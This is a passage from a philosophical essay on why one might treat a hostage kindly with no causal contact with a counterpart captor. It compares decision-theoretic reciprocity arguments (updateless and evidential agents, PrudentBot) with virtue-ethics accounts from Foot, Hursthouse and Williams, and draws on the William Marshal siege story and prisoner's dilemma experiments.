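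This doesn't fit the hostage case well. If you were kind to your hostage while your counterpart exploited, you would experience a payoff of 9, as if all were well. But most of that 9 represents your loved one's good treatment, and your peace of mind doesn't help her if she is being mistreated.

### A rock marked "cooperate"

Reciprocity without contact gives you no reason to be kind to someone whose kindness doesn't depend on yours, which is why PrudentBot exploits agents that are unconditionally kind. In the extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, an agent who cares only about his own payoff defects, even if he is updateless. Updateless agents cooperate with each other because they do better that way, not because they are fond of cooperators.

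The counterpart might be like the rock. Perhaps he is kind to every captive on principle, or has hired a devoted nurse who would look after your loved one no matter what you did. Or he may be unable to tell whether you will be kind and simply hope for the best. In that case too, his kindness doesn't depend on yours, and you lose nothing by betraying him.

A duty to return good received would forbid this. Nobody owes a rock anything, but most people would feel they owed more to a man who was kind unconditionally than to one who was kind only because he predicted they would be kind too. His unconditional kindness strengthens the reason from gratitude, even though it removes the reason from reciprocity without contact.

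An updateless agent might still spare the loved one of someone who is always kind, when other possible counterparts would hold it against him if he didn't. Suppose some counterparts are kind only to people who wouldn't exploit the always kind, and the rest are always kind. If you are kind to all of them, you get 9 every time. If you exploit all of them, you get 11 from those who are always kind and 1 from the others. Kindness is the better policy if more than one in five counterparts are conditionally kind. Human counterparts might well be conditionally kind, since people tend to distrust those who exploit the always kind. But then you would be sparing the loved one to protect your reputation with other people.

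Oesterheld accepts a related limit. He thinks it is safe to leave out agents who don't cooperate in this way, because doing so gives those who do cooperate no reason to leave you out. That would exclude young children, animals and the many philosophers who follow CDT. Oesterheld says he cares about all of them for other reasons. He says that someone who is kind only for what he gets in return is like an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment.

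### To whom you owe it

The hostage made no bargain with you and may not know that you and the counterpart ever thought about each other. On the argument from reciprocity, you are kind for the sake of your own loved one, and the hostage matters only because the counterpart loves them. Suppose the counterpart had left behind a treasured violin instead, and you could either look after it at the same small sacrifice or burn it for warmth for the same small gain. If the counterpart cared about the violin just as much, then on this argument you would have exactly the same reason to spare it.

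But a person, unlike a violin, can have a complaint against you. *Universalizing and The We* quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who holds that when you wrong someone, the person you harm has "a privileged basis for moral complaint", because you acted without regard for them. If you exploit the hostage, reciprocity without contact implies at most that you reasoned badly about your own interests, which is a criticism anyone could make, not just the hostage.

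One could try to extend owencb's kind of trade to the hostage by asking whether they would have spared you if they had been the captor. The reason would then at least depend on the hostage and not just on the counterpart. But a hostage who would have exploited you would have no claim to kindness, and neither would a baby, who could not have made such a trade.

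## Virtue as a reason, and where it parts from reciprocity

Most people would think mistreating a baby is at least as bad as mistreating an adult, even though a baby can't take part in any bargain. In *[SEQ RERUN] Living in Many Worlds*, asr gave "virtue-ethics grounds" as his reason for sparing the hostage but didn't explain them. That reason could account for the judgment about babies, because it doesn't rest on a bargain. Philosophers who write about virtue have supplied most of the missing argument.

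### What a good person responds to

Virtue ethics starts from good character, while rival approaches to morality start from duties or consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), having a virtue means both behaving well and accepting certain facts as reasons. An honest person avoids a lie because it would be a lie, so someone who deals honestly because honesty is the best policy, or because he is afraid of getting caught, isn't yet an honest person.

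The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gave the most influential account of right action along these lines. *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action* (Kawall, 2014) explains her view that the right action is the one a virtuous person, acting in character, would take in the circumstances. She makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, where even the best option may be too terrible to call right. wedrifid's story isn't a tragic dilemma, since kindness leaves you only slightly worse off.

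Hursthouse argues that everyday words already give us plenty of rules for acting virtuously, such as "do what is kind" and "don't do what is cruel". This is her reply to critics who say ordinary people can't tell what a virtuous person would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dozens of vices to avoid. "Selfish", "harsh" and "mercenary" fit someone who exploits a hostage, and "calculating" fits someone who is kind only after working out that kindness is to their advantage.

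Kawall also discusses a harder objection, that saving a drowning person is right because it saves a life, and it seems beside the point that a virtuous person would do it. Hursthouse can accept this, because a virtuous person is herself responding to the fact that someone will drown. But then "a good person would spare the hostage" can't be asr's whole reason, because a good person must be responding to something about the hostage.

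Foot (1977), in *Euthanasia*, distinguished the virtues of justice and charity. Justice concerns what people owe each other, including leaving each other alone, and acting unjustly infringes a right. Charity attaches us to the good of other people. Pushing a child's head under the bathwater is unjust. Merely watching the child drown may infringe no right, but it shows a glaring lack of charity, and Foot thought it equally wicked.

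Exploiting a hostage against their will is both unjust and uncharitable. If the hostage freely offered to work, accepting would not be unjust, since people can waive their rights, but it might still be uncharitable if the bargain was bad for them.

Foot's distinction also points to an option wedrifid omitted, which is to leave the hostage alone, neither helping nor using them. With the illustrative payoffs, that would presumably be worth about 0 to you, compared with −1 for kindness and 1 for exploitation. Justice is the reason not to gain 1 by exploiting the hostage, and charity is the reason to give up 1 to be kind. But if the hostage depends on you for food, justice may require kindness too. Foot thought that some people have a right to be looked after, as children do by their parents and patients by their doctors. The hostage seems to have a similar claim on you if you took charge of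 them when the counterpart left.

### Duty and disgrace

You could also spare the hostage out of a duty not to harm the innocent. This duty overlaps with the virtue Foot calls justice, but you can fulfil it whatever your motive. A man who spares the hostage only for his daughter's sake has harmed nobody, so he has done his duty. He still lacks the virtue, because the hostage's claim played no part in his decision.

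Virtue also involves wanting the right things. Following Aristotle, philosophers distinguish full virtue from strength of will, which is the ability to do right despite temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the source of the difficulty matters. Sharing your food with the hostage when you are starving too is admirable, but struggling to do right because you would enjoy having a servant is less so.

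Michael Slote goes further, holding that the motive determines whether an act is acceptable. Kawall describes a cruel man who wants to hurt an innocent person and refrains only out of cowardice. On Slote's view, the man's restraint is unacceptable because it comes from a bad motive. This is hard to believe, because a cowardly captor who leaves his hostage alone has done what he should, even though nobody would admire him for it. Likewise, a captor moved only by reciprocity lacks the right motive, but it doesn't follow that he acted wrongly.

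asr's other motive, the worry that people would judge him dishonourable, lasts only as long as somebody might find out. Zuboff, in *A Justification of Moral Values*, describes a man called Gyges, after a character in Plato, who can press a button that kills a distant stranger and earns him £10. The death will look like an accident. To rule out a guilty conscience as well, a hypnotist can make Gyges forget what he did, or even believe that he saved a life.

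Zuboff often puts this case to people applying to study philosophy. A few conclude that Gyges has no reason to hold back. Most remain fairly confident that he has one but give up trying to say what it is. asr would have no disgrace to fear if he were alone with the hostage and the hypnotist were aboard, but the hostage would still have the same right to be left alone.

### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theories would have him reason that she is his wife and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams thought the second step was "one thought too many", because she might have hoped that her being his wife would be reason enough.

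A captor who is kind only after working out that *a* − *b* exceeds 0.2 seems to have had several thoughts too many, in Williams's sense. But the comparison with Williams's husband is awkward, because the captor is acting out of love for his daughter, which is the sort of attachment that Williams wanted to protect from moral theory. His daughter has no reason to complain, though the hostage might have hoped that he would act on a simpler thought.

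The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar example by Michael Stocker. You visit a friend in hospital and tell her that you came out of duty, or because it would maximise the general happiness, and she is less pleased to see you. Simon Keller points out that she would be no more pleased to hear that you came because a virtuous agent would have. A hostage might feel the same about a captor who spared them in order to be virtuous. A better reason would be that the hostage was frightened and a long way from home.

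Doing the calculation doesn't prove that someone has the wrong motive, though. A captor could be kind to the hostage all day and work out the probabilities in the evening out of curiosity about his daughter. The test is what he would do if the probabilities were different. Suppose he estimates *a* − *b* at 0.3 on Monday, then finds an old letter on Tuesday that lowers his estimate to 0.15. If he then puts the hostage to work, his kindness on Monday wasn't for the hostage's sake. Someone with both motives would stay kind and worry more about his daughter. Williams's objection therefore counts against people motivated only by reciprocity, and many people in this situation would probably have both motives.

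### King Stephen and William Marshal

In 1152, King Stephen of England had to decide what to do with a hostage whose father had broken his word. *How Young William Marshal Was Saved from Being Catapulted into a Castle* (2014) tells the story. Stephen was besieging a castle held by a nobleman, John Marshal, and agreed to a truce. John promised to surrender and gave Stephen his young son William as security. According to Berkshire History's *The Siege of 'Newbury Castle'*, John used the truce to strengthen the garrison and then refused to give up the castle. When he heard that the boy might die, he said he still had the anvils and hammers to make even finer sons.

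Stephen went with William to the place of execution. The boy, who was about five and didn't know what was happening, asked the Earl of Arundel for the weapon the earl was holding. According to *The History of William Marshal*, a medieval poem about William's life, Stephen wouldn't have let him hang that day for all the gold in France, because his heart was full of gentleness. Stephen's followers later persuaded him to agree to hurl the boy from a siege engine. William thought the sling was a swing, and Stephen relented again. Later Stephen played knights with him, using plants that grew around the castle.

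Reciprocity gave Stephen no reason to spare the boy, because John had already broken the agreement and claimed not to care what happened to his son. Stephen also had a causal reason to carry out his threat, since the two sides were still in contact and other people would take his next threat more seriously. An agent who had made the threat because it was the best policy, and who always kept to his policies, would have hanged the boy.

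John may have been counting on Stephen's mercy. *'The Greatest Knight' is the true story of a medieval knight*, in The Christian Science Monitor, suggests that John's indifference might have been a bluff. If so, he had judged the king correctly, and he kept the castle without losing his son. PrudentBot exploits unconditional kindness in the same way.

Stephen was probably not unusual. According to Adam Kosto's history *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, people often broke agreements secured by hostages, but their opponents rarely executed the hostages. Suppose a father values his son's safety at 10 and stands to gain 2 by breaking his word. The threat to his son deters him only if he thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the other side will carry it out. Merciful captors therefore make hostages less useful as security, though mercy may be worth that loss. The Magna Carta Project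 notes that the developing code of chivalry raised doubts about whether taking hostages was right at all.

The details may not be accurate. As De Re Militari's *History of William the Marshal* notes, the poet wrote a few years after William's death, some seventy years after the siege. Even if the story is true, Stephen isn't a perfect example of virtue, since he twice agreed to kill a five-year-old and might well have done it if the boy had been sullen and asked for nothing. Aristotle would have called his gentleness "natural virtue", a kind impulse that even a child can have, rather than the settled judgement of a good adult.

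### Five cases compared

The table shows what someone would do if he acted on only one of the three reasons. It uses the illustrative payoffs, except in the last row, where exploitation brings 20 instead of 1. The reciprocity column assumes he follows evidential decision theory (EDT).

| Case | Causal self-interest | Reciprocity without contact | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Exploit | Be kind if *a* − *b* is above 0.2 | Be kind |
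| You know the counterpart exploits | Exploit | Exploit | Be kind |
| You know he is kind to everyone | Exploit | Exploit | Be kind |
| He can't predict you | Exploit | Exploit, unless he decides as you do | Be kind |
| Exploiting brings you 20 | Exploit | Exploit | Be kind |

**Causal self-interest** favors exploiting in every case, because nothing you do can affect what happens to your loved one. Exploiting gains you 2 in the first four cases and 21 in the last.

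In the original case, reciprocity and virtue are both reasons to spare the hostage if the link between the two agents is strong enough. An observer who saw you spare the hostage couldn't tell which reason you were acting on.

Suppose you know, from the counterpart's past or from a message he sent, that he exploits. Your choice is then no further evidence of how he treats your loved one, so reciprocity gives you no reason to be kind. Even the updateless agent, who planned for both good and bad news, exploits when the news is bad. The virtue view still gives you a reason to spare the hostage, who is no more to blame for the counterpart's cruelty than William was for his father's broken promise. Even if you are furious with the counterpart, harming the hostage won't punish him, because he will never know about it.

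**You know he is kind to everyone.** He will spare your loved one whatever you do, so he is like the rock marked "cooperate". The hostage's own claim already gives a virtuous person a reason to spare them, and gratitude gives another.

**He can't predict you.** He may still make the same choice as you if he decides in the same way. Under the simple model of similarity, a chance above one in five that he does would make kindness worthwhile. If you have no reason to think he is similar, *a* and *b* are equal, and reciprocity favours exploitation. Virtue doesn't require prediction, so asr could doubt that the counterpart was possible and still want to spare the hostage.

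If exploiting the hostage brings you 20, being kind means giving up 21, while the counterpart's kindness is worth only 10 to you. Reciprocity wouldn't favour kindness here even if the counterpart were a perfect copy of you. With a perfect copy, it stops favouring kindness once exploitation brings you 9, and with a counterpart who is right 90 percent of the time, once it brings you 7. In practice, though, an act that gains you more may also do the hostage more harm. If your counterpart might do the same to your loved one, you have more at stake too, and reciprocity could favour kindness again.

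In the last case, what a virtuous person would do depends on what the 20 units are. If they are money or comfort, the hostage's right forbids mistreatment, however large the sum. Foot thought that rights can even forbid killing one person to save several, though she allowed rare exceptions, such as steering a runaway vehicle away from several people towards one. The hardest version would be one where your counterpart spares your daughter's life only if he predicted that you would mistreat his loved one. That might be a tragic dilemma in Hursthouse's sense, where a good person could make the right decision and still do something terrible.

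### What players did when they knew the other's move

Shafir and Tversky's 1992 prisoner's dilemma experiment gives some idea of how common these motives are. Eighty students played for points that could earn them money. If both players cooperated, they got 75 points each, and if both competed, they got 30 each. If only one competed, he got 85 and the other got 25. Each dilemma came up three times, against opponents the students believed were different. The students cooperated 37 percent of the time when they didn't know the other player's move, 16 percent when they knew he had cooperated, and 3 percent when they knew he had competed.

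Someone moved only by causal self-interest would never cooperate. Someone moved by reciprocity without contact would cooperate only when the other player's move was unknown and, with these payoffs, only if he thought the other player was more than 57 percent likely to match him. Someone moved by gratitude would cooperate with players known to have cooperated. Someone who was kind regardless of what the other player did would cooperate equally often in all three conditions.

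No single motive explains all three figures. Unconditional kindness can account for at most 3 percent of choices, because that is how often students cooperated when they knew the other player had competed. Gratitude and reciprocity without contact could together account for the rest, but Shafir and Tversky suggested that the 37 percent came from "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence a move the other player has already made, even though they don't really believe they can.

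Later experiments make the extra cooperation with players whose move is unknown look less reliable. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of "rational" decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) lists four studies, including the original. On average, players cooperated 45 percent of the time when they didn't know the other's move, 34 percent when they knew he had cooperated and 16 percent when they knew he had defected. The gap between the first two figures was 21 points in the original study, 18 in a 2006 study by Busemeyer and colleagues, 6 in Li and Taplin's 2002 study and 2 in Croson's 1999 study. In all four, players cooperated more with known cooperators than with known defectors. So there is better evidence that people return kindness than that they use reciprocity without contact.

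These games are a poor test of virtue, however, because a player who competes against a known competitor wrongs nobody. He only takes a few points from someone who tried to do the same to him, whereas the hostage hasn't tried to do anything to you. A better experiment would make an innocent third person bear the results of each player's choice.

### Whether virtue can justify its price

Zuboff's Gyges would ask why he should give up 2 units for a stranger. If we tell him that exploitation is unjust, he can agree that people call it unjust and still ask why he should care. Reciprocity at least offers him something he already wants.

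According to Philosophy Talk's *Philippa Foot* (2025), Foot once held that cultivating virtues such as justice is in our own rational self-interest, but later changed her mind. Her earlier view is hard to defend for each separate act, as the hostage case shows. No one will reward you for sparing the hostage, and an ordinary advantage such as a good reputation can't be the reason if nobody will ever know.

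Many virtue ethicists say instead that acting well is part of living well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who share their last crust and face starvation. On one view, they see that they can no longer have a flourishing life, while on the Stoic view they have succeeded in living well. On both views, they share the crust because someone is hungry, not in order to flourish. Someone with practical wisdom doesn't weigh the 2 units against the hostage's claim, though a well-meaning adolescent might.

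This explains how a virtuous person thinks, but it won't persuade Gyges, because it relies on an idea of living well that is already moral. He can prefer a comfortable life.

Zuboff tries to answer Gyges by appealing to Gyges's own desires. If you want to drink from a cup because you think it holds hot chocolate, but it holds hot mud, you don't really want to drink it. In the same way, Zuboff argues, your real desires are the ones you would have if you fully understood everything involved, including what it is like to be everyone affected. Gyges would then understand the value of the stranger's life as well as the value of £10, and would really want the stranger to live. The argument's weak point is its assumption that understanding the value of a life would make someone want to preserve it. A torturer may understand his victim's pain very well and enjoy it more as a result.

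But the argument from reciprocity also takes for granted that you care what happens to someone, in this case your loved one. Gyges could ask why that should matter when you will never see her again. Zuboff wants his brother, who lives across the Atlantic, to do well even if he himself never finds out. If we can want this for a brother without further reason, it isn't obvious why we would need one to want it for a hostage. Neither kind of reason can persuade someone who cares about nobody. The difference is that most people already love their families, while concern for a stranger varies a good deal from person to person.

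### How easily the reason from reciprocity could vanish

Reciprocity can recommend the right act for a reason that later disappears. Suppose you find in your ship's records that the counterpart's ship had a fault that would have killed everyone aboard within a day of leaving. You have no one left to protect, so reciprocity gives you almost no reason to go on being kind. The only thing that has changed about the hostage is that the person who loved them is dead, and most people would think that makes it more important to be kind.

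Doubts about human character also affect the two reasons differently. Some philosophers cite experiments in social psychology to argue that people's behaviour depends so much on their situation that there are no stable character traits. Virtue ethicists reply that a few observed acts are a poor guide to a trait as complex as a virtue. If the critics are even partly right, the counterpart will find it harder to predict you from your character, which weakens the reason from reciprocity because it depends on that prediction. You would also be less likely to act virtuously, but the hostage's claim on you doesn't depend on how predictable you are.

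### An updateless agent as a deontologist

An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may look as principled as a virtuous person. If he loses the coin toss for the only hostage, he may be kind even though only the hostage and those who love them will benefit in the actual world. An engineer would have an obvious reason to build such an agent before the toss, but it is harder to see what the agent himself could be thinking.

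McAllister, who wrote Wei Dai's rule as a formula, described three ways to understand an agent who follows it. The agent might regard every possible world as equally real and act for the good of them all. He might believe that only one world is actual, but still care about what would have happened in the others. Or he might care only about whether his act in the actual world is right, meaning that it scores highest on a formula his builder gave him. McAllister favoured this last reading, in which the agent is "the ultimate deontologist", someone who does his duty regardless of the consequences.

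On this reading, the agent who pays Omega $100 hasn't really lost anything, because all he wanted was to do the right thing, and he did. McAllister concluded that nobody could truly mug such an agent, because that would mean asking him to give up doing right.

One commenter objected that this reading would fit any agent, since an agent built always to take the first option offered could be just as pleased with himself. Another thought that it merely treated the whole agent as a black box and labelled the contents "right". McAllister granted that the reading doesn't help us understand UDT as a decision theory, and offered it only as a way to imagine what it might feel like to be such an agent.

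A further problem is that the hostage case begins with someone who loves the person on the other ship and values her good treatment at 10, whereas McAllister's deontologist doesn't love her. The 10 is just a number in his formula, and as long as he had followed the formula, he would be equally content whether or not she was well.

The agent's duty isn't owed to the hostage. If the counterpart would have rewarded exploitation, the formula would favour it, and the agent would exploit the hostage, equally satisfied that he had done right. A deontologist who believed in a duty not to harm the innocent would refuse, and so would a virtuous person.

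### A virtue chosen for its advantages

You might still choose to become virtuous because it benefits you, just as Frank thought a capacity for guilt can benefit the person who has it. Suppose a share *f* of counterparts are kind to anyone they expect to be kind, and the rest exploit people who are kind unconditionally. If they can all read you perfectly, your expected payoff is 10*f* − 1 if you are unconditionally kind and 1 if you always exploit. Virtue therefore benefits you more than exploitation if more than one counterpart in five rewards unconditional kindness.

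Conditional kindness avoids the losses to exploiters, so it would do better still if counterparts recognised it as often. But it may be harder to recognise. Suppose every counterpart rewards kindness but recognises unconditional kindness 90 percent of the time and conditional kindness only 70 percent. The unconditionally kind person can then expect 8, while the conditionally kind person can expect 6.6, even if he always knows what the counterpart will do. People who are kind to everyone leave more evidence of their kindness, so they may be easier to recognise, but nobody has measured this advantage in anything like the hostage case.

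A virtue chosen for its advantages can still be genuine. Parents may teach a child honesty partly because honest people do well, and the child can grow up to hate lying for its own sake. Whether someone has the virtue depends on the reasons he acts on afterwards, so a person who keeps checking whether kindness still benefits him has only adopted a policy of being kind.
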